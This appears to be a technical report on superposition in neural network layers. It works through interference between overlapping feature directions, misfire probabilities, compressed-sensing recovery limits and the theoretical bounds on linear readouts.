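# Error tolerance and interference budgets in compressed neural representations

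## Overlapping features and the interference they cause

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of d numbers, called its activations, where d is the layer's number of dimensions. This list can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers can describe what happens inside a network in terms of directions, lengths and angles. The layers of current language models have thousands of dimensions, but the texts these models process differ in far more than a few thousand ways. Many researchers therefore suspect that a layer represents many more properties than it has dimensions. It can do so only if the properties overlap in the activations, and then each property slightly disturbs the others. This disturbance is called interference. Networks work despite interference,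 but how they do so, how much of it they can absorb before they make a mistake, and whether the remaining mistakes could matter for safety are open questions. The evidence on these questions varies widely in strength.

### Features as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Much of the current vocabulary goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who treat each feature as a direction. When the feature is present, the network adds a particular vector, the *feature direction*, to the layer's activations. When several features are present, it adds several vectors. The activations h of a layer that stores m features are then

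h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength on the current input, with aᵢ = 0 if the feature is absent. A well-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a model: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to the vector for "queen".

Most of the theory of interference assumes this picture, but how far it holds is an empirical question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes three kinds of evidence for it. Simple linear tests can detect many features in the activations, and adding or subtracting a single direction can change a model's behaviour in the expected way. Automated methods that split activations into sums of directions have also recovered large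 numbers of features that researchers can read and steer in this way. The survey also lists exceptions, including features that occupy several dimensions, and treats the picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

The overlap between two directions of length one is their inner product, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Perpendicular directions do not interfere, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d of them. Chan (2024), in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, notes that the number of directions that are *nearly* perpendicular to one another, within some fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with d. A layer with a few thousand dimensions could therefore hold an enormous number of features, each overlapping slightly with the rest. A layer is said to be in *superposition* when it represents more features than it has dimensions,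 so that the feature directions overlap.

### Why overlap can be worth its cost

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case of overlap, in which two features share a single dimension. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, so the activation is 1 if only the first is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is.

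The decoder recovers the features with a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a standard neural network function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. It applies the ReLU to the activation to get the first feature, and to the activation with its sign flipped to get the second. This works perfectly unless both features are present, in which case +1 and −1 cancel, the activation is 0, and the decoder outputs 0 for both, as if they were absent.

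Two features that share a dimension are both present with probability p², and each is then misread, for an expected 2p² errors per input. Without superposition, the dimension represents only the first feature, and an error occurs whenever the second is present, for an expected p errors per input. Sharing produces fewer errors whenever p is below one half, and fifty times fewer at p = 0.01.

Sparsity and the ReLU make it worthwhile to store features in pairs that point in opposite directions. *Sparsity* means that only a few of the stored features, k out of m, are active on any one input. Shi and colleagues show that without the ReLU, the best linear decoder recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features become. Elhage and colleagues had identified both factors in 2022, when they trained small networks that learned such pairs without being designed to.

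The decoder in the example still fails on exactly those inputs that contain both features. These errors are rare, and anyone who knows the two directions can predict them completely.

### Where overlap occurs in a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of d numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, so the same d numbers hold the sum of the token's initial vector and the output of every layer so far.

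After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of the residual stream with that token's direction. A higher score makes the token more likely to come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define its calculations, to lower the *training loss*, which is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually followed.

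At this final step, Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, computes more than 128,000 next-token scores from 4,096 dimensions, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each score has its own direction, which makes over thirty directions per dimension. They cannot all be perpendicular, so some must overlap.

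The case for superposition is weaker in the layers in between, because nobody has a list of the features there. Researchers estimate them, often with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These networks have recovered millions of candidate features from large models, many of them easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in language models a hypothesis, partly because sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

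### One readout, worked through

A *readout* is a calculation that recovers one feature's value, or a function of several, from the activations. The plainest readout of feature j takes the inner product of the activations with that feature's own direction. Stevinson and colleagues split the result into two parts:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), where the sum runs over every feature i other than j

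The first part is the value the readout is supposed to return, and the second is the interference. Each other active feature adds its strength multiplied by its overlap with direction j to the interference, while inactive features add nothing.

Suppose a layer has d = 4,000 dimensions, close to the width of Llama 3 8B, and its feature directions are random vectors of length one. Suppose also that each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and that k = 20 features are present.

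The overlap between two random directions in a space of d = 4,000 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016. An overlap is the coordinate of one unit vector along the other. Because the squares of a unit vector's 4,000 coordinates add up to one, a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√4,000.

The readout of an absent feature should be 0, but it is actually the sum of twenty overlaps, some positive and some negative, which partly cancel. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum has a variance of 20/4,000 = 0.005 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. More generally, *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the interference on a single readout as of order √(k/d). For a closely related set-up, the paper also derives the exact distribution of the interference, which is normal once the length of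 the activation vector is known.

Finally, suppose the network treats a feature as present when its readout exceeds 0.5. An absent feature would be misread as present only if interference exceeded 0.5, which is about seven standard deviations from zero. The chance of that is about one in a trillion. The chance of missing a present feature is nearly the same, because its readout is 1 plus nineteen small overlaps, which would have to add up to less than −0.5.

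Three terms describe this situation:

- The *margin* is the distance between a readout's interference-free value and the threshold at which the decision changes. In the example it is 0.5 for absent and present features alike.
- A *misfire* is a readout that reports a feature as present when it is absent, or the reverse, because of interference.
- The *interference budget* is the total interference that a readout can absorb before its decision changes. The margin sets its size, and all sources of interference draw on it together.

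A steady error too small to cause a misfire on its own can still make one much more likely. Suppose an error left over from an earlier layer raises the readout by a steady 0.2. This is well below the threshold of 0.5, but it uses up two fifths of the interference budget. The remaining 0.3 is a little over four standard deviations of the ordinary interference from the twenty active features. The chance of a misfire therefore rises from one in a trillion to about one in 90,000, a roughly ten-million-fold increase.

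More active features have a similar effect, as the same calculation shows for larger values of k, with d still at 4,000 and the threshold at 0.5:

| Active features (k) | Standard deviation of the interference | Margin in standard deviations | Chance that an absent feature misfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | 7.1 | about 1 in a trillion |
| 50 | 0.11 | 4.5 | about 1 in 260,000 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 3.2 | about 1 in 1,300 |
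| 200 | 0.22 | 2.2 | about 1 in 80 |

The number of stored features, m, does not itself affect the interference in this readout. Even a million more features would add none as long as they stayed inactive. But each feature has its own readout, and even a tiny failure rate per readout adds up over enough of them.

Networks can approximate the threshold with a ReLU and a negative *bias*, a fixed amount that the network subtracts before applying the ReLU. With k = 20 and a bias of −0.2, the readouts of all but about one in 430 absent features become exactly zero, so the interference on them does not reach the next layer. As Shi and colleagues point out, the bias also shrinks real signals, so a feature that is present now reads about 0.8 instead of 1.

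The figure of seven standard deviations depends on directions being random and active features being unrelated, and neither is guaranteed in a trained network. Related features often occur together, and training may place their directions closer than chance would. If ten of the twenty active features each overlapped the direction being read by 0.05, with the same sign, they would contribute 0.5 in total and use up the whole budget, though each overlap is small. Features that tend to occur together can also support one another's readouts, as Shi and colleagues note, so correlation is not always harmful. The calculation is best treated as a baseline for unrelated features and inputs not chosen maliciously.

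"Interference budget" is itself only a convenient name for a quantity that the literature treats under several others. Li and colleagues use "margin", and in their account a unit fails when interference crosses it, which is the closest match. Elhage and colleagues write of "noise" that a network tolerates. Shi and colleagues call the unwanted part of a readout "cross-talk" and define superposition relative to a "tolerance". Their tolerance, however, limits the *average* error in recovering a feature, whereas a margin limits the error on a single input, and the two can come apart. In the example of two features in one dimension, the average error becomes negligible as the features become rare, and yet the decoder still fails every time both are present. (The letters vary as well. Shi and colleagues use d for the number of features and m for the number of dimensions, the reverse of the notation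 above.)

### Interference during training is a different problem

The interference described so far occurs when a trained network processes a single input. It requires other features to be active at the same time, and it lasts only as long as that input.

Overlap also causes interference during training. Suppose training makes a unit in the next layer respond more strongly to feature A by adding 0.5 times A's direction to the unit's weights. The unit's response to any other feature B then changes by 0.5 times the overlap between A and B. If the overlap is 0.016, the change is only 0.008, but training consists of many such steps, and their effects stay in the weights. Training on A can therefore change how the network handles B even if the two never occur in the same input.

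This second kind of interference is one suspected cause of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, studied it in an artificial setting where they knew every feature in advance. They trained a small network on a series of tasks and measured how strongly it represented each feature, using the length of the feature's direction, and how much the feature overlapped with the others in total. Weak features with heavy overlap lost the most strength. Strong features with equally heavy overlap lost much less, so overlap alone did not determine which features the network forgot in this toy setting.

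Forgetting and misfires require different remedies and different evidence. The interference budget covers only the finished network. A model could have ample margins on every readout even if its features disturbed one another badly during training.

### Rotated directions are not overlapping directions

A second, more common mistake is to treat results about individual neurons as proof of superposition, and therefore of interference. A neuron is a single number in a layer's list of activations, and researchers often find neurons that are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Chan cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them.

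A neuron that responds to several features does not prove that the features' directions overlap. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample with two features and two neurons. At first, each feature has its own neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular. A readout along either direction therefore picks up nothing from the other feature, and rotating back restores the original arrangement with no loss of information. With five features in the same two dimensions, at least some of the directions must overlap, so no rotation can separate them all.

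Interference depends on the inner products between feature directions, which rotation leaves unchanged, and not on what single neurons respond to. Neurons can also be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features, even when there are enough neurons to give each feature its own. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 example of this from Lecomte and colleagues. Chan thinks superposition probably explains a substantial share of the polysemantic neurons in real models, but offers no measurement to support this judgement. A count of polysemantic neurons is of little use for estimating how close a model's readouts come to misfiring.

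Several kinds of evidence do bear on that question. Mathematical proofs come first. They establish how many features a layer of an idealised network can store and read back, how often errors occur across many readouts, and what reliable computation over many layers requires, a problem with a much older counterpart in the theory of error-correcting codes. Experiments on small networks with known features then test whether training produces arrangements like those in the proofs. Measurements inside language models come next, followed by attack experiments, in which someone deliberately adds up interference until a network fails. The last two kinds are reports of misbehaviour that researchers have attributed to overlapping features and statistical methods for predicting rare failures.

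## Proofs about storing features and reading them back

The most firmly established results about superposition concern a layer that only stores features. They limit how small the overlaps can be and how many features can be active before a *decoder* makes mistakes. A decoder is a procedure that turns activations back into feature values. The limits differ greatly between decoders, and a network's own layers do not run the most powerful decoders.

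### The smallest possible overlap

In 1974 Welch proved how much m unit vectors must overlap when they share d dimensions and m is larger than d:

largest overlap ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

Welch was interested in signals for multichannel communications, as *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) recounts, but the proof applies to any vectors. It starts with an m × m table of the overlaps, with vᵢ · vⱼ in row i and column j. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes) add up to m. Because the vectors have only d dimensions, at most d eigenvalues differ from zero. The squared entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal, so it is at least m²/d. Subtracting the diagonal leaves at least m(m − d)/d for the sum of the squared overlaps between different features.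 The largest squared overlap is at least the average, which gives the bound.

For d = 4,000 and m = 100,000, the bound is 0.0155. Random directions in that space typically overlap by 0.0158, so no arrangement could make the typical overlap much smaller than that.

This makes the bound a poor test of whether training has found an efficient arrangement. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, used a version of the bound that covers every linear readout, including readouts along a vector other than the feature's own direction. For each set of directions, they compared the mean squared interference under the best linear readout with the theoretical minimum. Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum. All 40 matrices they examined from released models, including 24 from sparse autoencoders, did worse than random directions, at 0.6% to 20% above the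 minimum.

The released matrices miss the minimum because they divide the available dimensions unequally among features, and a set of directions reaches the minimum only if every feature gets an equal share. Sparse autoencoders fitted to an untrained copy of one model were within 0.7% of the minimum, so the inequality reflects what the model had learned. The effect on a single readout is modest. If the readout from the earlier example, with 20 active features, had 20% more mean squared interference, its chance of a misfire would rise from about one in a trillion to about one in 18 billion. The training objective can have a much larger effect. Among the small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained themselves, those trained on squared error ended at 19 to 32 times the minimum, while those trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, stayed within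 0.02% of it.

### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

As m grows, the Welch bound levels off at 1/√d. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 shows how many directions fit if somewhat larger overlaps are acceptable, which the Welch bound does not. By the lemma, any n points fit into a space whose dimension is proportional to log n / ε², with the distances between them changed by a factor of at most 1 + ε. Applied to m perpendicular vectors, the lemma gives m nearly perpendicular vectors in far fewer dimensions.

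Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give a short direct proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. The proof uses m vectors with d entries, each +1/√d or −1/√d with the sign chosen at random. The overlap of two vectors is then an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this average is more than a tolerance μ from zero is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds the tolerance is at most m²·exp(−dμ²/2). If this bound is below 1, at least one choice of signs keeps every pair within the tolerance.

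In d = 4,000 dimensions with a tolerance of μ = 0.1, the argument guarantees about 22,000 directions. Doubling the tolerance to 0.2 raises the guarantee to about 2 × 10¹⁷. But the exponential growth begins only once dμ² is large. In 768 dimensions with a tolerance of 0.1, the same argument guarantees six directions, although 768 perpendicular ones fit. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) uses surface areas to derive an upper limit of about 10¹⁰⁰ for that case, and calls such estimates "quite useless". Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, settled the general rate by proving a conjectured formula for the smallest sufficient dimension, correct up to a constant factor for every number of points and every distortion.

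Recovery can fail even when each pair of directions overlaps only slightly, because a layer stores sums of directions. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three directions in a plane at 120 degrees, which is as far apart as three directions can be. If only one feature is present, a ReLU decoder recovers it perfectly. If all three are present with equal strength, the vectors cancel and the activations are zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features present.

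### Recovering many values from few numbers

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover the terms of such sums. A typical problem is to reconstruct an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels. In this report's notation, the unknowns are the m feature values a₁, …, aₘ, at most k of which are nonzero. The measurements are the d activations, h = Va, where the columns of the matrix V are the feature directions. The decoder has to recover a from V and h.

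With fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many lists of values reproduce h exactly, but sparsity narrows them down. Donoho and Tanner (2005) note in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* that 2k + 1 random measurements determine a k-sparse list uniquely. Finding that list, however, generally means trying one set of k features after another, and there are more than 10⁸¹ ways to choose 20 features from 100,000.

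A practical decoder needs directions that satisfy a stronger condition, *restricted isometry*. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, state it as follows. For every list of values c with at most S entries that are not zero,

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Vc‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

where ‖c‖ is the length of c as a vector and δ is a small number. In other words, every small group of feature directions behaves almost as if its members were perpendicular. The three directions at 120 degrees violate the condition badly, since the values (1, 1, 1) have length √3 and V sends them to zero.

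The condition rules out such collisions if it holds for S = 2k. Suppose two k-sparse lists produced the same activations. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and V would map it to zero. Under the condition, the only vector with so few nonzero entries that V maps to zero is the zero vector, so the lists must be the same. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use this argument to define when a language model's features are recoverable at all.

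To find the right list without trying every combination, the decoder picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that reproduce h. This favours sparse answers. For example, the solution to x + 2y = 2 with the smallest sum of absolute values is x = 0, y = 1, while minimising the sum of squares gives x = 0.4, y = 0.8, where both unknowns are nonzero. Minimising the sum of absolute values is a linear program, a well-understood kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently even with many unknowns.

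If V satisfies restricted isometry with a small enough δ, the minimisation recovers every k-sparse list exactly. *Topics in Compressed Sensing* (2009) reports Candes's sharper version of this condition, which requires δ < √2 − 1 (about 0.41) for groups of 2k directions. Random directions meet such conditions with very high probability once d is of order k·log(m/k). The required width d grows in proportion to the number of active features and only logarithmically with the number of stored features.

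Recovery also tolerates noise in the activations. Suppose an error vector of length at most η is added to them, and the decoder accepts any list that reproduces the noisy activations to within η. Candes and colleagues proved that the recovered values then differ from the true ones by at most a constant times η, where the constant is about 8.8 when δ is 1/5 for groups of 4k directions. No decoder could do fundamentally better, because even one given the set of active features would make an error about as large as the noise. A similar bound holds when many other features are weakly active.

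This result gives an interference budget. With a decision threshold of 0.5 and features that are either 0 or 1, it guarantees that the decoder is right if the noise has length at most 0.5/8.8, or about 0.06. The activation vector for 20 active features has length about 4.5, so the guaranteed budget is a little over 1% of that. The guarantee covers the worst possible noise, and ordinary noise would do less damage.

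### A sharp boundary between success and failure

How many features can be active before the minimisation fails? Donoho and Tanner answered this by translating the problem into geometry, where recovery succeeds if a face of a high-dimensional solid survives projection into d dimensions. For random directions and m much larger than d, the minimisation recovers a *typical* k-sparse list if

d > 2k·log(m/d)

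with natural logarithms. Recovering *every* k-sparse list, including one that an adversary picks, takes roughly e ≈ 2.7 times as many dimensions.

For d = 4,000 and m = 100,000, the formula for typical lists gives a limit of about 620 active features. The formula for all lists gives about 280, which is somewhat too high because that approximation becomes accurate only slowly as m/d grows. Both limits are far above what the simple readout can handle. With 200 active features, the plain inner product wrongly reports about one absent feature in 80 as active, while the minimisation normally recovers all 100,000 values exactly from the same 4,000 numbers.

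As the problem grows, the probability of successful recovery tends to 1 on one side of the limit and to 0 beyond it. The proof assumes that the entries of V are independent normal random numbers. In *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, Donoho and Tanner (2009) tested eight other kinds of matrix, some with strong regularities, by solving 2,948,000 recovery problems. The limit was in nearly the same place for every kind. Small discrepancies were statistically detectable but shrank as the problems grew, and the zone between success and failure narrowed in proportion to 1/√m.

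The experiment makes it plausible that the boundary does not depend on fine details of the directions. This evidence does not extend to trained networks, because all the matrices came from a few mathematical recipes and Donoho and Tanner chose the active features at random.

### What linear readouts can guarantee

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often conflate. Features are linearly *represented* if the activations are a sum of feature directions, and linearly *accessible* if an inner product with some fixed vector recovers each feature. Accessibility is the stricter requirement. Compressed sensing needs only linear representation, because its decoder can be any function of the activations.

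To measure the difference, they asked how many dimensions are needed for one linear readout per feature to be accurate to within ε on every possible combination of k active features, with strengths between −1 and 1. Both the feature directions and the readout vectors may be chosen as favourably as possible. For a fixed ε, they proved that

- a width of order k²·log m is enough, and
- a width of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary.

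The required dimension d therefore grows nearly quadratically with k, whereas in compressed sensing it grows linearly. In both cases, m can grow exponentially with d when k is fixed.

The proof that k²·log m dimensions are enough is short. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features add at most ε of interference in total, and the random-sign construction supplies directions with overlaps that small. For 20 active features out of 100,000 and an error below 0.5, this construction needs about 74,000 dimensions, which saves little over giving each feature its own dimension.

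The proof that a nearly quadratic width is necessary has to rule out every other arrangement as well, including those in which readout vectors differ from feature directions. It goes in four steps:

1. Write into an m × m table how strongly each readout responds to each feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. The rank of the table, meaning the number of independent rows, is at most d.
2. A theorem by Alon shows that a table of low rank with ones on its diagonal must have a sizeable entry elsewhere. Applied to one group of features after another, it shows that if d is too small, *every* group of about m/(4k) features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
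3. Turán's theorem, a classic result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are a great many such pairs. At least one readout must suffer this much interference from 2k different features.
4. Of those 2k features, at least k push the readout in the same direction. An input that contains exactly these k features produces an interference above ε, so the readout fails.

Adding a bias and a ReLU does not help because both preserve order. If an input without the feature produces a higher inner product than an input with it, no threshold can separate the two. Garg and colleagues proved that nearly the same lower bound holds when each readout only has to decide whether a feature is present. Larger activations do not help either. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out that they scale up signal and interference by the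 same factor.

The lower bound is consistent with the earlier example, in which 4,000 dimensions and 20 active features gave a misfire rate of one in a trillion, because the two concern different inputs. The example assumed that the active features were unrelated to the readout, while the lower bound comes from inputs that combine the worst possible features. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, the 20 that overlap most with a given readout would together contribute about 1.2, more than twice the interference budget of 0.5. Eight of them would be enough to use it up. The layer is therefore extremely reliable on random combinations of features but certain to fail on some particular ones.

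The table compares the decoders, leaving out constant factors except in the first row.

| Decoder | What it achieves | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Search through all sets of k features | Exact values, every combination | 2k + 1 |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | Exact values, every combination | k·log(m/k) |
| One linear readout per feature, with or without a threshold | Bounded error or correct decision, every combination | Between (k²/log k)·log(m/k) and k²·log m |
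| One linear readout per feature, with a threshold | Fixed misfire rate per readout, random combinations | k |

The last row concerns a single readout. Keeping all m readouts correct at once is harder.

### Why the threshold matters for average error

A ReLU or threshold cannot improve the guarantee over all combinations, but it can greatly reduce the average error. Shi and colleagues calculate that, for the two features that share one dimension, each present with probability p, the ReLU decoder leaves a fraction p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, or about 1% at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder always leaves half unexplained, because the activation is the difference of two equally variable quantities and a linear rule cannot separate their contributions.

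When m uncorrelated features of equal variance are stored in d dimensions, even the best linear decoder leaves at least a fraction 1 − d/m of their variance unexplained on average. That fraction is one half when there are twice as many features as dimensions, and 96% for 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions.

A linear decoder can score poorly on a layer whose readouts are almost always correct. If 20 of the 100,000 features are present in each input, each feature appears in only one of 5,000 inputs, so its variance is 0.0002. The interference on its readout has a variance of 0.005, 25 times as large. Nearly all of this error consists of small disturbances on absent features, well below 0.5, which a threshold removes. A poor score for a linear decoder therefore does not show that the information is missing or even hard to extract.

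### Linear probes and sparse inference in practice

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared decoders on artificial data with known features. They generated sparse lists of up to 10,000 feature values, compressed them into fewer dimensions with a fixed matrix, and used each decoder to predict whether one particular feature exceeded 0.5. The test inputs contained combinations of features that never occurred in training. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test data paired feature 1 with feature 3. A decoder that had learned to use feature 2 as a sign of feature 1 would then fail.

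Sparse inference, which solves a version of the compressed-sensing problem separately for each input, was right about 97% of the time on the new combinations at every scale when it was given the true feature directions. On problems with up to 500 features, linear probes, which are linear readouts fitted to labelled examples, reached 83%, compared with 92% for sparse inference with directions learned from the data. The probes recovered the underlying values less well as the number of features grew. At 10,000 features, the correlation between recovered and true values was below 0.1, even though the probes had been fitted to the true values.

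The set-up was hard for linear methods. One series of tests stored 100 features, ten of them active, in 47 dimensions, very close to the limit for sparse inference. With random directions, the interference on a readout would have a standard deviation of about 0.25, nearly as large as the spread of the feature's own values. The experiment confirms that sparse inference can work in a regime where linear readouts fail, but it does not show that language models operate in that regime.

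Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider an example with a million features, 100 of them active at once. If all unknown constants equal 1, the formulas give about 920 dimensions for sparse inference and 20,000 for linear readouts. A typical model has 4,096 dimensions, which lies between the two. Donoho and Tanner's formula, which includes the constant, raises the lower figure to about 1,300 for typical inputs. The higher figure is less certain, because its constant is unknown and it covers the worst combinations of active features.

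They found almost no difference in tests on real models. On eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, sparse inference with learned directions averaged 95.8% and linear probes averaged 95.6%. These tasks could not reveal the failure seen in the artificial data because they did not deliberately include new combinations of concepts. No public benchmark withholds known combinations.

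Sparse inference has its own weakness, because it must be given the feature directions. With 5,000 artificial features, the learned directions had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Sparse autoencoders had the same problem, and replacing their encoder with sparse inference on the same directions did not overcome it.

### What a layer can do for itself

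A network layer takes inner products, adds biases and applies a simple function such as a ReLU. It does not solve an optimisation problem for each input, so it belongs in the linear rows of the table. A researcher who knew the feature directions could solve that problem and recover values from a model's activations that the next layer can read only with interference.

Several layers together might do better. The usual algorithms for sparse inference repeat a linear map followed by a threshold, and researchers have built networks whose layers imitate these steps. But each step updates an estimate of all m feature values, and a layer with d dimensions has too few to store them separately. Garg and colleagues leave open how powerful two-layer decoders are.

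A network also does not need to recover every feature. The next layer only has to read the features it uses, though it must then compute new features from them, which takes more dimensions than storage alone. The network does not need to be right on every possible combination of features either. With a few thousand dimensions and many active features it could not be, so it has to rely on harmful combinations being rare.

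## Proofs about rare errors among many readouts

Rarity protects a layer from harmful combinations of features only if those combinations are rare across all its readouts together. In the example with d = 4,000 dimensions and k = 20 active features, a single readout misfires about once in a trillion inputs. But a layer that stores m = 100,000 features has 100,000 readouts, and later computations may depend on any of them.

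### From one readout to a whole layer

The figure for a single readout comes from the tail of the normal distribution. The chance that a normal quantity lies more than x standard deviations above its mean is slightly less than

exp(−x²/2) / (x√(2π))

Here x is the margin divided by the standard deviation of the interference, or 0.5/√(k/d). In the example, x is 7.07, so the chance of an error is 7.7 × 10⁻¹³ per readout.

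The *union bound* extends this to the whole layer. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related. For the 99,980 absent features, this sum is about 7.7 × 10⁻⁸, or one misfire in 13 million inputs. The 20 active features add almost nothing. If each token counts as one input, a billion tokens would produce about 77 misfires in this layer.

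Doubling the number of active features to k = 40 raises the standard deviation to 0.1 and shrinks the margin to five standard deviations. Each readout then misfires with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 370,000 times the probability at k = 20, and the layer misfires on about one input in 35.

| Active features (k) | Margin in standard deviations | Expected misfires among 100,000 readouts |
|---|---|---|
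| 20 | 7.1 | 1 in 13 million inputs |
| 30 | 5.8 | 1 in 2,600 inputs |
| 40 | 5.0 | 1 in 35 inputs |
| 50 | 4.5 | 2 in 5 inputs |
| 100 | 3.2 | 78 on every input |

The exponent x²/2 equals d/(8k), so misfires become rare once d exceeds roughly 8k ln m. For 100,000 features, this is about 1,840 dimensions at k = 20 and 3,680 at k = 40, which is why the layer with 4,000 dimensions is close to failing at k = 40. The number of stored features matters much less than k. Ten times as many features would produce ten times as many misfires, but at k = 20 about 370 extra dimensions would make up for that.

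The union bound does not require the readouts to be independent, but the normal tail assumes random directions and unrelated active features. The resulting error rate is an average over possible directions as well as inputs. A trained network has one fixed set of directions, so the same few combinations of features cause errors every time they occur.

### The exact distribution of the readouts

Li and colleagues replace these approximations with exact statements about a simple model. Each feature direction consists of d independent normal numbers with variance 1/d, so its length is close to one. Each input activates k features, with every set of k equally likely, and the activations h are the sum of the active features' directions.

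The direction of an absent feature is independent of h, and the inner product of independent normal numbers with a fixed vector is normal. Given the length of h, the readouts of absent features are therefore independent normal quantities with standard deviation ‖h‖/√d, which is close to √(k/d). The readouts of active features also vary normally around a common value near 1, but they depend on each other because their directions add up to h, so their readouts add up to h · h, the squared length of h. If one of these readouts is above the common value, the others are slightly lower on average.

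Readout errors for absent features are almost independent, so when misfires are rare, an input that causes one usually causes only one. This changes when a later layer combines several readouts.

### Two standards of reliability

The simplest such combination is the AND of two features, which is true if both are active. For example, a unit might detect text that is both in French and about law by adding the two readouts and comparing the sum with a threshold. Without interference the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious threshold is 1.5, midway between 1 and 2. Li and colleagues give the next layer one such unit, or *gate*, for every pair of features, which is about five billion gates for 100,000 features.

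They then ask how large d must be under two criteria. The first requires the expected number of wrong outputs per input to approach zero as the network grows. The second requires the probability that all outputs are correct to approach one. Meeting the first criterion guarantees the second, because the probability of at least one error cannot exceed the expected number of errors. The reverse does not hold, because a few inputs could produce enough errors to keep the expected number from approaching zero.

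If m grows faster than any power of k, the required dimensions are:

| Criterion | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong outputs approaches zero | 16k·log m | 4k·log m |
| All outputs correct with probability approaching one | 8k·log m | 2k·log m |

These limits are sharp, meaning that in a large enough network the criterion holds at any fixed percentage above the limit and fails at any fixed percentage below it. If m instead grows only slightly faster than k, so that log m and log k are nearly equal, all four limits become 32k·log k.

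The constant 16 comes from the same two steps as before. About km critical gates have exactly one active input. The inputs to each should sum to 1, which leaves a margin of 0.5, and the interference from two readouts has a variance of about 2k/d. Each gate therefore errs with probability about exp(−d/(16k)), and the expected number of errors vanishes once d exceeds 16k·log(km). This threshold is about 16k·log m when log k is negligible compared with log m.

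To find out when *all* outputs are correct, it is enough to look at the worst gate, which pairs the active feature with the highest readout and the absent feature with the highest readout. The largest of n independent normal quantities lies about √(2·log n) standard deviations above the mean. The sum for the worst gate is therefore too high by about

√(k/d) · (√(2·log k) + √(2·log m))

Keeping this below 0.5 requires d > 8k·(√log k + √log m)², which approaches 8k·log m.

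The two calculations differ because the km gates share only about m readouts. Li and colleagues picture this as a ball and a box. Each gate is a point in a plane, and its coordinates are the excesses of its active and absent readouts. The points form a grid inside a rectangle, the box, because the same readouts recur in many gates. If every gate had independent interference, the points would instead fill a disc, a two-dimensional ball, which reaches further towards the region where gates fail. An expected count depends only on each gate's own error chance, so it is the same as if the points filled the disc.

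### What a better threshold buys

A network sets its threshold through the bias, so changing the threshold requires no extra dimensions. At a threshold of 1.5, gates with one active input and gates with two both have a margin of 0.5. About km gates have one active input, but only about k²/2 have two. The smaller group contains far fewer extreme cases, so a smaller margin is enough for it.

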